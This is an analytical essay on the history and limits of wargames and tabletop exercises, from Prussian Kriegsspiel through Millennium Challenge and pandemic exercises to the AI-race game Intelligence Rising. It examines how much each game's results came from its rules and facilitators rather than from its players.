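# Wargames and Tabletop Exercises, from Prussian Kriegsspiel to AI Governance Simulations

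## Prussian Kriegsspiel and the kinds of game that followed

A wargame is a simulated contest in which people play decision-makers facing an opponent who also makes decisions, so each choice changes what happens next. The Prussian army adopted one in 1824, and armed forces, ministries, companies and emergency services now use many kinds. They also use a looser format, the tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a crisis and say what they would do as it unfolds. Subjects include convoy escort, epidemics and, in a game called Intelligence Rising, the race to build advanced AI. People use these games hoping that decisions made with nothing at stake will tell them something about real ones, but whether that happens depends a good deal on how the game works.

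There is no generally accepted definition of a wargame. The working definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) is a "scenario-based warfare model" in which events "affect, and are affected by, the decisions made by the players". The Ministry preferred this to NATO's definition of the time, which covered any simulation of a military operation that followed set rules and data but didn't mention players. NATO's own wargaming handbook now calls for players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback.

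A wargame must have players. A computer model of a battle is expensive to set up, but an analyst can then rerun it many times with small variations. A wargame is cheap to set up but takes up a lot of senior people's time, and no two runs match. An umpire may well use a model to work out who wins a fight, but the model is then a tool within the game. A scenario document tells a background story and stops where somebody has to make a decision. A field exercise puts real people and equipment on real ground, while most wargames use only a map and some counters. These terms are used loosely, and the Ministry itself describes the US Navy's fleet exercises between the world wars as "live wargames".

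Most military games have a Blue side, whose plans the game tests, and a Red side, which plays its opponent. They also have a sponsor, the organisation that pays for the game and will use the result, so what the sponsor wants matters. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College argued in 1966 that a game can give commanders either experience of making decisions or information for making them, and that a designer does better to aim at one. For games meant to provide information, the Ministry says plainly that a single run can show that an outcome is plausible, but not that it is probable.

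### One turn of the 1824 game

Johann Hellwig, a college professor in Braunschweig, published a wargame in 1780 that used an enlarged chessboard with coloured squares for terrain. *Models of war 1770–1830* (Schuurman, 2017) describes the designers of this period as trading realism against simplicity. Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, a Prussian lieutenant who was improving on his father's game, strongly favoured realism. He replaced the squares with topographic maps, which the Prussian army had possessed for barely a decade. At his scale of 1:8,000, a kilometre of ground took up 12.5 centimetres on the map. The lead tokens for the troops were roughly to the same scale, so a column filled about as much of a road on the map as it would on the ground.

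Each turn represented two minutes. Suppose Blue wants to take a bridge. Blue's officers, Red's officers and the umpires sit in separate rooms, each group with its own map. Blue's commander writes an order to an imaginary subordinate for the battalion on the road to cross the bridge. Red's commander writes an order to a battery behind a wood. Both sides hand their orders to the umpires, who move all the units together, each at the moment its order would take effect. At a walking pace of 75 metres a minute, the battalion covers 150 metres, so its token moves just under two centimetres on the map.

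Only the umpires' map shows the true positions of both sides, as the Conflict Simulation Group at the University of Würzburg explains in *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"*. The umpires can see that the battalion has walked into the battery's view. They look up the guns' firepower in a table, roll dice to account for chance, and record the losses. Another table gives the losses for hand-to-hand combat, and the rules also cover surprise attacks and supporting lines. An umpire can overrule an absurd dice result, according to Military History Now's *Kriegsspiel* (2019). The umpires then send Blue the kind of message the battalion's commander might have written, reporting artillery fire from somewhere near the wood. Blue's officers put a token on their own map where they think the guns are, and nobody corrects them if they are wrong.

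Kriegsspiel used dice from the beginning. Heinemann, in *Kriegsspiel dice*, connects them with what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the tendency of things in war to go wrong. The players never had to touch the dice or even know the rules. They read a map, wrote orders that a stranger had to understand, and made decisions based on late and partial news, which is close to what a staff officer does in a war. The game could teach this work even if its loss tables were somewhat inaccurate. But a general who wanted to know how many men he would lose at a bridge needed accurate tables, because the answer came directly from them.

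Karl von Müffling, chief of the Prussian general staff, saw a demonstration in 1824 and called the game "a school for war". Within weeks he obtained a royal edict ordering every regiment to buy a set and play regularly in winter. Helmuth von Moltke, who later led the general staff, was just as keen. After Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870, other armies copied the game, and by the end of the century nearly every industrialised army had one. The victories were a weak reason to adopt it, because Prussia's neighbours copied several parts of its military organisation at once and could not tell which part had led to the victories.

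### Tables or the umpire's judgement

The 1824 game was slow. Each turn represented two minutes, so an eight-hour battle took 240 turns, each with measuring and dice rolls. *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes how play became more competitive and the rules more detailed, until officers were exploiting the rulebook instead of studying tactics. In the 1870s Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a Prussian staff officer, proposed dropping the tables used to determine results. In his "free" Kriegsspiel, an umpire who understood war considered what each side was attempting and ruled on the result.

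Adjudication means deciding what a move achieves. Rigid adjudication uses fixed rules, data and dice, while free adjudication leaves the decision to the umpire. Free adjudication is faster and can handle cases that no table foresaw, such as tired troops blundering into an ambush at dusk, but it is less repeatable. Wargame Developments (2019), a society of hobby designers who like the free game, concedes in its handbook that free adjudication rests on the umpire's "whims and fancies". It replies that a rulebook also rests on the whims of its author, who isn't present at the game.

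Printed rules still have advantages over an umpire's judgment. An outsider can read a table and dispute a number in it, and the table applies equally to a general and a lieutenant. The free game had problems in both respects. Its first umpires had fought in the wars of the 1860s and 1870s, and players seldom argued with them. As those men retired, their successors ruled with less authority, and an umpire might feel obliged to give way to a player who outranked him.

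*"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel* (Henning, 2021) shows that rigid play continued alongside free play for decades, though histories often report that the free game replaced it. Henning collected all the surviving Prussian rulesets she knew of from 1824 to 1903, 18 in total. The books shrank from 71 pages in 1824 to 21 in 1862, but grew again after 1875, to 112 pages in one case. Almost all of them use dice. Only one, from 1903, does without them, and another from the same year leaves the choice to the umpire. A hasty reader could take Jakob Meckel's 1875 rules for a game without dice, but Meckel stresses the importance of dice several times. Henning's evidence is limited to printed rules, however, and an umpire who needs no rules has little reason to publish any. Her list contains nothing by Verdy du Vernois.

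Most designers now combine fixed rules with an umpire's judgment. In what the Ministry of Defence calls semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result and the umpire may change it. Alternatively, players and umpires can decide the outcome together. The Ministry warns that an umpire who trims extreme results towards the average can hide how badly a plan fails when luck turns against it. Whichever method a designer picks, the players' choices provide the new information, while what each move achieves depends mostly on what the umpire or the rule-writers already believed about war.

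### Governments, hobbyists and arguments

Loss tables don't help predict whether an ally will stand firm. In the 1950s the Social Science Division of RAND, the American research corporation, spent about five years on a procedure for studying foreign affairs in which teams played governments. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) saw three uses for it: teaching the players, finding problems for research, and testing a strategy before it was used in earnest. The third is much the boldest claim, because colleagues playing Moscow can test a strategy only against RAND's idea of Moscow, which may or may not be accurate.

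In *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) said that the idea of grown men playing these new games still raised eyebrows, though the service schools were already experimenting with them. The economist Thomas Schelling took them up and in 1961 ran games on a crisis over Berlin for officials in Washington. His best-known argument for gaming is that an analyst, however careful, cannot list the things that would never occur to him, but an opponent in the next room can think of some of them. This is a more modest claim than that a game can test a strategy, and it holds even if the opponent is a poor likeness of the real one.

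*Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971), written at RAND, described a dilemma in designing political games. Critics dismissed free-form games as unscientific because nobody could replicate them, but rigid games excluded any interesting development that the designer had not written in. The Prussian dispute over rigid and free Kriegsspiel had concerned the same choice in military games.

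Commercial publishers sold wargames to the public, from Charles Roberts's *Tactics* in 1954 to the many titles of Simulations Publications Inc. (SPI) in the 1970s. This gave professionals a stock of cheap, tested designs to adapt. On the morning of 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff asked Mark Herman for a game of the crisis. By three that afternoon, he had adapted his commercial board game *Gulf Strike* and begun to play.

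Some later designers instead removed nearly all the numbers. In a seminar game, a small group of experts argue about a situation and make decisions, usually with an umpire judging the consequences. The matrix game gives that argument a structure. In *Free Engle Matrix Games*, Engle dates his invention of it to 1988. A player states an action, its result and three reasons why it should happen, then rolls two dice. The action succeeds on a total of 7 or more. The "matrix" was originally a set of cue words to prompt ideas. In 1991, two British hobbyists ran an early game about the Peninsular War with seven players and 54 cue cards. One of the hobbyists recalled in Wargaming Miscellany's *28 years later* (2016) that nobody needed the cards after a couple of turns.

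In the version that Professional Wargaming's *Kazhdyy Gorod* teaches to beginners, the other players may answer with reasons against. The setting is a restless city in an invented former Soviet republic. The police chief announces that his officers will disperse the protesters in the old industrial zone, and offers four reasons:

- his men are experienced and do not fear an unarmed crowd;
- they have light armoured vehicles and can gather quickly;
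- the police in this country may use more force than Western ones;
- the zone has few places to hide and plenty of room to run.

The facilitator, an umpire who also leads the discussion, accepts all four. The other players object that factory walls will keep the vehicles out, and that the protesters can arm themselves with pipes and lumps of concrete. The facilitator considers both objections weak and counts them together as one. The police chief therefore adds three to his roll, four minus one.

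Two dice can fall in 36 ways, and 21 of them total 7 or more, so a move with no net argument succeeds 58% of the time. One net argument in favour means that a 6 will do (26 ways, or 72%). Two bring the chance to 83%. With three, the police chief needs only a 4 on the dice, and 33 of the 36 throws give him that, or 92%. Had the facilitator allowed both objections in full, the figure would have been 83%. (The same rules suggest three dice and a target of 10 for anyone who wants an even chance. That is a slip: 10 or more comes up 62.5% of the time, and the even target is 11.)

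The 92% reflects how many reasons the player thought of and how many the facilitator accepted, so it should not be read as an estimate of how such a police operation would go. More articulate players will do better. The game is useful for the arguments it produces. If the roll fails, players can use the objections already raised to explain why. Each player gets only one action a turn and so has to show what they think matters most. Players may not argue that another player agrees to something, because that player is present and can answer for themselves.

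### How a tabletop exercise is built

The tabletop exercise usually has no opponent either. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the standard US method in the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). FEMA classes the tabletop as a discussion-based exercise, separate from the drills and full-scale exercises in which crews and vehicles move.

A county might want to test whether its plan for a contaminated water supply would work. The planning team first sets objectives specific enough for an evaluator to check, such as "decide within an hour who warns the public" rather than "improve communication". It then writes a scenario that forces those decisions, in which a treatment plant reports an odd test result on a Friday evening. Next, the team writes injects, which are pieces of new information that the organisers give the players during the exercise.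 One inject might be a hospital's report of forty patients with the same symptoms, and another might be the laboratory's withdrawal of its first finding.

During the exercise, a facilitator presents the situation and asks each agency what it would do, on whose authority, and whom it would call first, while evaluators take notes on how well the discussion meets the objectives. FEMA's training page *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes basic tabletops, in which players work through a list of problems in a fixed scenario, from more complex ones, in which injects keep changing the scenario.

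Even then, no player controls the contamination. The organisers wrote the injects beforehand, so a clever answer from the county's health officer may not change what happens next. This is hardly a wargame by the Ministry of Defence's definition. The Ministry also quotes the political scientist Rex Brynen, who distinguishes wargames from structured discussions without adversarial play or consequences that follow from the players' actions. Such a discussion can still reveal a gap in a plan without an opponent. For example, two agencies may discover that each expected the other to issue the warning.

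As soon as play ends, the participants hold a "hotwash", a discussion of what went well and what did not, and the exercise staff hold their own debrief. The evaluators then look for root causes and write an after-action report, which describes what the exercise showed and what should change. Officials review the draft at an after-action meeting. The resulting improvement plan assigns each correction an owner and a deadline, and the agency is supposed to track the corrections until they are done. Some FEMA grants require these documents. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA estimated that 253 state, local and tribal governments would file 471 reports, plans and requests for exercise support a year, at about 31 hours' work each.

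## Military and pandemic exercises compared with what happened next

An improvement plan is untested until something like its scenario happens. This happened after several military games and pandemic exercises, sometimes within months. In most of these cases, the players had already encountered some of the same problems, but their organisations made very uneven use of the warning.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

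US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters responsible for getting the American services to fight together, ran Millennium Challenge from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million, and Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls it the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history at that time. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, over 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations, some using real aircraft and ships and others in linked computer simulations. Congress had ordered the game, and its main purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information would let an American force win in weeks a war that used to take months.

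The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Blue had about 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, who played a rogue commander holding part of a Gulf state and some disputed islands. Van Riper had reason to doubt that the game would be fair. In the command's game the previous year, the umpires told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, though Blue had never known where they were. He complained, and the command promised him an honest game next time. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, said publicly that Red could win.

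Blue opened with an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper explained his decision to strike first in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report he finished before play ended. Washington had announced a policy of pre-emption, Blue's ships were already in the Gulf, and his two attempts to open talks had failed. On 26 July he flew about two thirds of his attack aircraft over land as a rehearsal, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait, and he decided to attack.

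Red fired missiles from shore launchers, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats packed with explosives rammed Blue's fleet. Van Riper had relied on couriers and light signals, so Blue had few communications to intercept. Zenko reports that Blue lost 19 ships, including the carrier. Van Riper thought the attack took five or ten minutes.

Kernan had paratroopers, marines and transport aircraft waiting to carry out a real landing, so he told the umpires to refloat the fleet. According to Van Riper's report, they ended up counting four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He wrote that they had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise".

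Red had been under some limits from the start, such as a ban on beginning significant attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning. From 29 July the exercise director went much further and sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. It could not fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops or use its chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the control staff had Red's garrisons surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find Red's commander, so the staff scripted his location each day until his scheduled death on 9 August. Van Riper had given up command on the sixth day and stayed on as an adviser.

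The Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a press briefing, records the organisers' defence. Kernan argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. In a war, Blue would have waited for a nerve agent to disperse or landed somewhere else, but it could do neither because the command had the large C-17 transports for only 36 hours. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended refloating the fleet on the grounds that nobody learns anything from a force that dies on the first day and sits idle for the next thirteen.

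Kernan also doubted that the sinking showed much about real ships. The live vessels had to keep to training lanes close to the American coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match, so the fleet sat within sight of Red's shore instead of over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' self-defence systems in the model because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Van Riper's partial answer was that a retired naval officer had rescored the attack without the hits from air-launched missiles, which a known fault had prevented Blue's missiles from engaging. This saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The rescoring did not correct for the fleet's position, though, and 19 ships is a poor estimate of what a real fleet would lose in such an attack.

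Restarting the game was reasonable, but Blue's victory was not evidence for the doctrine under test, because the control staff had scripted it. Kernan told reporters that "we did not preconceive anything". Zenko, however, quotes an admission in the command's 752-page final report that the staff had limited Red's freedom "to the point where the end state was scripted". The command kept the report from the public for about a decade.

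Even so, Blue's staff failed to foresee the opening attack, a finding that doesn't depend on the number of ships. They were using a new method called operational net assessment, which was meant to pool intelligence and predict how an enemy would react. Major General Dean Cash, whose directorate had developed it, said at the briefing that "obviously, it failed", since the organisers could see the strike coming. Kernan put forward only two of his four main concepts as ready. He held back net assessment and "effects-based operations", though he still expected the second to become the American way of war. In 2008 General James Mattis, a later head of the command, told his staff to stop using the term "effects-based operations".

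Bell, who admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy", set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands. Anderson, who had played on the Red side, and Dilegge argue in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that Joint Forces Command never recovered its credibility. Van Riper's report stayed secret until 2024, eleven years after Nate Jones requested it. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024) reports Jones's view that its findings foreshadowed the challenges of invading Iraq in 2003. This is only loosely true. Iraq sank no American warship in 2003, but in both the exercise and the invasion, American technology handled irregular fighters and simple communications badly.

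### Midway and Newport

Japanese umpires had also returned a sunk carrier to play. In early May 1942, the Combined Fleet held a rehearsal aboard the battleship *Yamato* for its coming attack on Midway. Matome Ugaki, chief of staff to the admiral who had planned the attack, presided. When bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, an umpire named Masatake Okumiya rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which spared the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* was still counted as sunk, but it returned for the next operation in the series. A month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

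Ugaki's ruling was more defensible than the usual story about rigging suggests. He was ruling on an attack by land-based bombers, and in the real battle aircraft from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without scoring one hit. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Three hits was, if anything, generous to the Americans, and the Prussian rules already allowed an umpire to overrule a freak throw of the dice. Bringing back the *Kaga* for a later phase was no worse than Kernan's refloating.

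The more serious failure concerned a question that Ugaki himself raised. He asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its own aircraft were away bombing the island. Its staff had no good answer, and the plan went on assuming that the American carriers would come out late. They were already waiting north-east of Midway. (The story comes from a postwar book by Okumiya and the aviator Mitsuo Fuchida, and later historians have caught Fuchida out on other points.)

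The US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, had been wargaming a conflict with Japan since soon after the First World War. Students fought many versions of the war rather than testing a single plan, and according to CIMSEC, the repetition gave officers a shared understanding of how they would fight. In the early games, players often sent the battle fleet straight across the Pacific, and it arrived short of fuel and in no state to fight. Later players learned to take island bases on the way. Joseph Reeves, who had studied and taught at the college, took over the navy's aircraft squadrons in 1925. He crowded far more planes onto the navy's first carrier because he had seen in the games how much the size of a single strike mattered.

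Chester Nimitz, who studied at the Naval War College in Newport in the early 1920s and later commanded in the Pacific, said in 1960 that nothing in the war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. That can't be quite right. The college's games prepared officers well for the kind of war their rules could represent, but the players did not know about Japan's long-range torpedo, which sank American cruisers in night battles off Guadalcanal. They also paid little attention to submarine attacks on merchant shipping, which did much to defeat Japan.

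### Bombing North Vietnam and fighting a nuclear war

In September 1964 the Pentagon ran the wargame SIGMA II-64 to examine whether bombing North Vietnam would weaken the insurgency in the South. Blue, the American team, included the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the head of the CIA and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. Harry Rowen, a Defense Department official, played Ho Chi Minh. Blue mined the harbour at Haiphong and bombed every target on its original list until all were destroyed, but men and supplies kept moving south. The game suggested that gradual bombing would strengthen the North's will, and that a larger ground war would require declaring a national emergency and reduce the president's support at home.

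Similar warnings had come earlier. War on the Rocks quotes the director of a game that year, who thought the North could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam could deliver by air and commando raids. In March 1965 President Johnson nevertheless began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign that gradually intensified, lasted until 1968, and did not stop the North. *The US Decision to Go Big*, a CIA study by Ford, concludes that policymakers ignored both intelligence estimates and game results that didn't support their plans, because they were convinced that bombing was the only hope of keeping morale in Saigon from collapsing.

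SIGMA II-64 has since gained a reputation for predicting the Vietnam War, which it only partly deserves. The game also ended with American air strikes on China and a confrontation with a Chinese division in Laos, neither of which happened. An official reading the results in 1964 could not have known which parts would prove accurate. LeMay, for one, came away wanting a short, overwhelming air campaign, which the game had not tried.

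Proud Prophet, played in June 1983, is by contrast reputed to have changed policy. Its players used real American war plans, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took part. Officials who would hold those jobs in an actual crisis rarely played in such games. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken's 2012 account, the American side used a few nuclear weapons to persuade the Soviet side to stop. The Soviet side took this as an attack and responded in kind, and the exchange escalated until half a billion people had died in the game. Bracken credits the shock with ending loose talk in Washington about limited nuclear war.

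Proud Prophet may have helped, but much of the record is still secret, and there were other possible influences in 1983, including a war scare over a NATO exercise that November and a president who already hated the idea of nuclear war. American planners also kept limited nuclear options afterwards. Proud Prophet was a single run, which limits its value as evidence about escalation.

### How sponsors and senior players distort games

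Superiors ignored the players' work in SIGMA II-64, but people can also damage a game earlier, during its design or play. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College names three groups who do this: the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. They are rarely experts in game design, and they often care how the game comes out. He borrows a list of conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects an experiment to repeat exactly. All three can easily be true of people with a stake in a wargame.

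Downes-Martin's evidence is mostly what he has seen himself. In one case, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play, which damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had asked for the game. In another, a sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what the sponsor's first priority was. He insisted on hearing it from the sponsor, who flatly contradicted them.

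He therefore wants the director to ask the sponsor four questions in person: what do you want, why do you want it, why don't you have it already, and when do you leave this post? A result that arrives after the sponsor has left will probably have no effect. Senior players should agree beforehand to play the game as designed, and the sponsor should not control the funding. If a superior orders a change during play, the director should explain the likely harm, then obey and record who ordered the change and what effect it had.

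Millennium Challenge went against nearly all of this advice. Cash told reporters that his own directorate had developed the concepts and designed the experiment that tested them. Van Riper, a player, kept the most candid record of the changes, which was put in a safe. The remedies also require a lot of courage from one person. A director who halts a game in front of several generals needs the backing of his superiors, who are the first of the three witches.

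### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

Pandemic exercises seldom have a Red side to restrain, so their failures tend to come later, when the problems they identify go unfixed. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and scores of hospitals and local health departments. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza home from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The organisers set the toll in advance at 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead.

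In a draft after-action report that October, officials wrote that agencies had disagreed about whether the health department or FEMA was in charge. The health department lacked the money and clear legal powers to lead. States did not know how to ask for supplies, and the country could not make enough masks, ventilators or drugs for itself. Cities and states also made different decisions about closing schools.

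Most of this happened again within six months. In March 2020 the White House transferred leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA in the middle of the emergency, and states bid against one another for masks and ventilators. COVID-19 eventually killed more than 1.1 million Americans.

Washington had little time to act on the exercise. The draft was about ten weeks old when doctors in Wuhan noticed the first patients, and building mask factories takes longer than that. However, the shortages were already well known by 2019, and one more report added little pressure to fix them. The exercise also simulated influenza, for which laboratories already had tests, so planners had little reason to ask what would happen if a test for a new virus failed, as the government's first COVID-19 kits did in February 2020.

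### Cygnus, the inquiry and Pegasus

Britain had more time to prepare. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic in its seventh week, with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths expected. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. They were especially worried about social care, where nobody had a workable plan for a surge of patients leaving hospital. They listed 22 detailed lessons, but the government had completed only eight by June 2020, partly because officials had been moved to prepare for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged patients into care homes without testing them, and many residents of the homes died.

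The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its first report of July 2024, found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The Cygnus scenario began after the virus had spread everywhere, so its players practised coping with mass illness and had no reason to consider whether they could have stopped it. Alice, a much smaller exercise in the same year as Cygnus, did use a coronavirus, and its participants asked for work on quarantine and contact tracing, but little came of the request. Carrying out all 22 lessons of Cygnus would have helped the care homes, but it would not have given Britain a system for tracing contacts.

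The inquiry asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and a plan of action within six. Exercise Pegasus followed in the autumn of 2025. Ministers and officials across the UK worked through the emergence, containment and spread of a new virus from the enterovirus group, which includes poliovirus. The exercise began when the disease emerged, so players could still try to contain it. This corrected the main fault of Cygnus. Whether Pegasus improves the next response will depend on how many of the resulting actions are completed.

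### The Johns Hopkins exercises and Cyber Storm

A health security centre at Johns Hopkins University has run a series of tabletop exercises in which former officials and other prominent people play a national or international council. In Dark Winter (2001), the players had too little vaccine for a smallpox attack. The organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney that September, and within months the government ordered enough vaccine for every American. This is the best evidence that any of these exercises influenced policy, but the anthrax letters that autumn would have been a strong motive alone. Critics objected that each smallpox patient in the game infected ten others, more than most past outbreaks suggest. Event 201, in October 2019, simulated a new coronavirus that killed 65 million people. Its recommendations on supplies, travel and false information were sensible but came too late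 to affect the early response to COVID-19, and the centre had to explain that it had not predicted the pandemic.

Cyber Storm, which the US Department of Homeland Security began in 2006 and has repeated every two years or so, simulates a large cyberattack on companies and government at once. Players mostly stay at their own desks and learn of scripted events by telephone and email, so the exercise tests whether they call the right people. The third exercise, in 2010, tested a draft national plan for responding to cyber incidents, which gave officials a chance to correct it before they needed it. In 2008, Congress's auditors found that the department had finished most of the tasks it set itself after the first exercise, but that some of the same difficulties had recurred in the second.

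## Games about the race to advanced AI

Historians can compare the pandemic exercises Crimson Contagion and Cygnus with COVID-19, but most games about the race to advanced AI cannot yet be compared with real events because the crises they depict lie in the future. Anyone judging these games has to ask instead how much of each result came from the players and how much the designers had built in before play began.

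Intelligence Rising is the best documented of these games. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived it after joining a three-person role-play about the future of AI on a visit to Oxford in 2017. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, that role-play "did not end well". For its first two years the game had no fixed rules. Players could choose their own roles, and a facilitator decided what their moves achieved, much like the umpire in free Kriegsspiel. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox report that patterns were hard to see across such varied games, and they describe the structure they had begun to add.

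### A turn of Intelligence Rising

The structured game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn stands for two years. A session lasts about four hours and often covers ten to fourteen years.

The teams begin each turn by negotiating, and then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team gets two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of. Alphabet might open research offices in Africa, while the Chinese government might bribe engineers at an American company to hand over secrets. Each team also divides its research effort among the projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances lead to which others. Players can keep either kind of move secret from the other teams.

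Once every team has committed to its moves, the facilitator resolves them all together. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it had assigned to a project. Policy actions draw on the team's budget and its scores for soft power (influence), hard power (armed force) and cyber power. The facilitator decides what these actions achieve. New AI products also create "concerns", such as disinformation, which lower a global stability score unless somebody deals with them. The United States holds a presidential election every second turn, and the facilitator settles it with dice after allowing for unrest, the economy and foreign meddling.

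The tree ends in what the designers call radically transformative AI, a system that would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches it can deploy the system, and a dice roll determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone.

In one online game, the American and Chinese players spent six game years negotiating a treaty to stop nearly all research on more capable AI. China meanwhile built a large lead in cyber power, so the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's development of cyber weapons. Alphabet instead went straight to building the final system, and did so openly because its player had not worked out how to make the move secret. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States replied with nuclear weapons. With no serious rival left, China spent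 years checking its own system, rolled successfully for safety and took over the world.

### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry about AI risk. Existing groups, including four AI companies, two insurers and seven think tanks or charities, arranged the rest. In at least ten games, most players already worked in AI development or governance.

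Three facilitators ran all the games but filled in a form afterwards for only 17 of them, or 40%. A fourth author, who had not run any games, gave the facilitators the forms from the games they had each run, as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed the patterns he had noticed, and the three grouped their lists together. The results are therefore mostly the considered memories of three people, and most of the patterns were not counted.

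When research was public, the companies almost always raced one another. Teams very commonly broke into each other's systems to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or research secrets, and a leading team often discovered late in the game that it had lost its advantage. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it deploying the final system.

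Government players tended to respond to problems that had already appeared, and some were still busy with misinformation when the companies were close to the final system. Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Teams agreed to slow down or to build the final system jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity secretly broke the agreement.

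No team delayed deployment because of safety worries, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. China's caution in the treaty game looks like an exception, if that game was among the 43. Some groups did pause research before anyone reached the final system, and their games often ended better.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues take these patterns seriously as a guide to policy, recommending, for instance, that governments prepare options for nationalising AI companies well before they might need them. That may be good advice, but the games give it less support than readers might infer from the number 43.

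### Rules that come back as findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies "will race ahead" and leave states to deal with the consequences unless governments act early through regulation or foresight. Governments do fall behind in most games, but this mainly shows that the rules work as intended. Any team limited to two policy actions every two years would struggle to keep up with a stream of new concerns. The rules do allow governments to act early, so the players' failure to do so is still some evidence, though it is hard to say how much.

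Most of the reported patterns combine something from the rules with something from the players:

| Pattern | What the rules or the facilitator supplied | What the players added |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react late | Two policy actions per turn, and new concerns from each advance in AI | Spending those actions on old problems |
| Companies race | Victory conditions, and research effort to spend every turn | Leaving safety work until the end |
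| Treaties break down | A private question to each party: comply or defect? | The decision to defect |
| Nationalisation is harder in the United States | Extra checks for resistance in Congress or the courts | Leaving the attempt until late in the game |
| China and its company act as one | Two separate teams | Sitting together and planning jointly, without any instruction to do so |
| Nobody delays deployment | An explicit offer to wait | Turning the offer down |

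The dice are also part of the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it unacceptable that humanity's survival should so often depend on a roll of the dice, but the designers chose to include that roll. The facilitator usually asks for it even when every party has kept a treaty to go slowly. The roll reflects the designers' view that nobody can be sure an advanced AI system is safe, which is reasonable, but they held that view before anyone played the game.

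The players' most striking addition was their refusal to wait. Many of them knew about AI risk, so ignorance is a poor explanation. However, they were playing executives and presidents, whom they may have expected to be reckless. They were also near the end of a four-hour session, when a bad roll would lead only to a gloomy closing story. An American player in the treaty game was unnerved afterwards at having backed Alphabet's gamble, and partly blamed the rules, which allowed one side to win or everyone to lose but no shared victory. Real companies also compete to be first, but their executives would have to live with the result.

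A facilitator can influence a game's plot unintentionally. In the treaty game, the Chinese player had been considering only cyberattacks until the facilitator said in a private call that other countries would condone the use of force, and the strike on Alphabet followed. If this happens often, attacks by the runner-up partly reflect what three facilitators expect runners-up to do.

Players usually portrayed China's government as steadier than the American one and at least as serious about safety. The facilitators write that they have grown more accepting of China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. These findings need even more care, because most of the players came from Europe and North America and were showing how people like themselves imagine the Chinese government. RAND's staff had the same difficulty in the 1950s when they played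 the Soviet government. The facilitators admit that even American players were bad at switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

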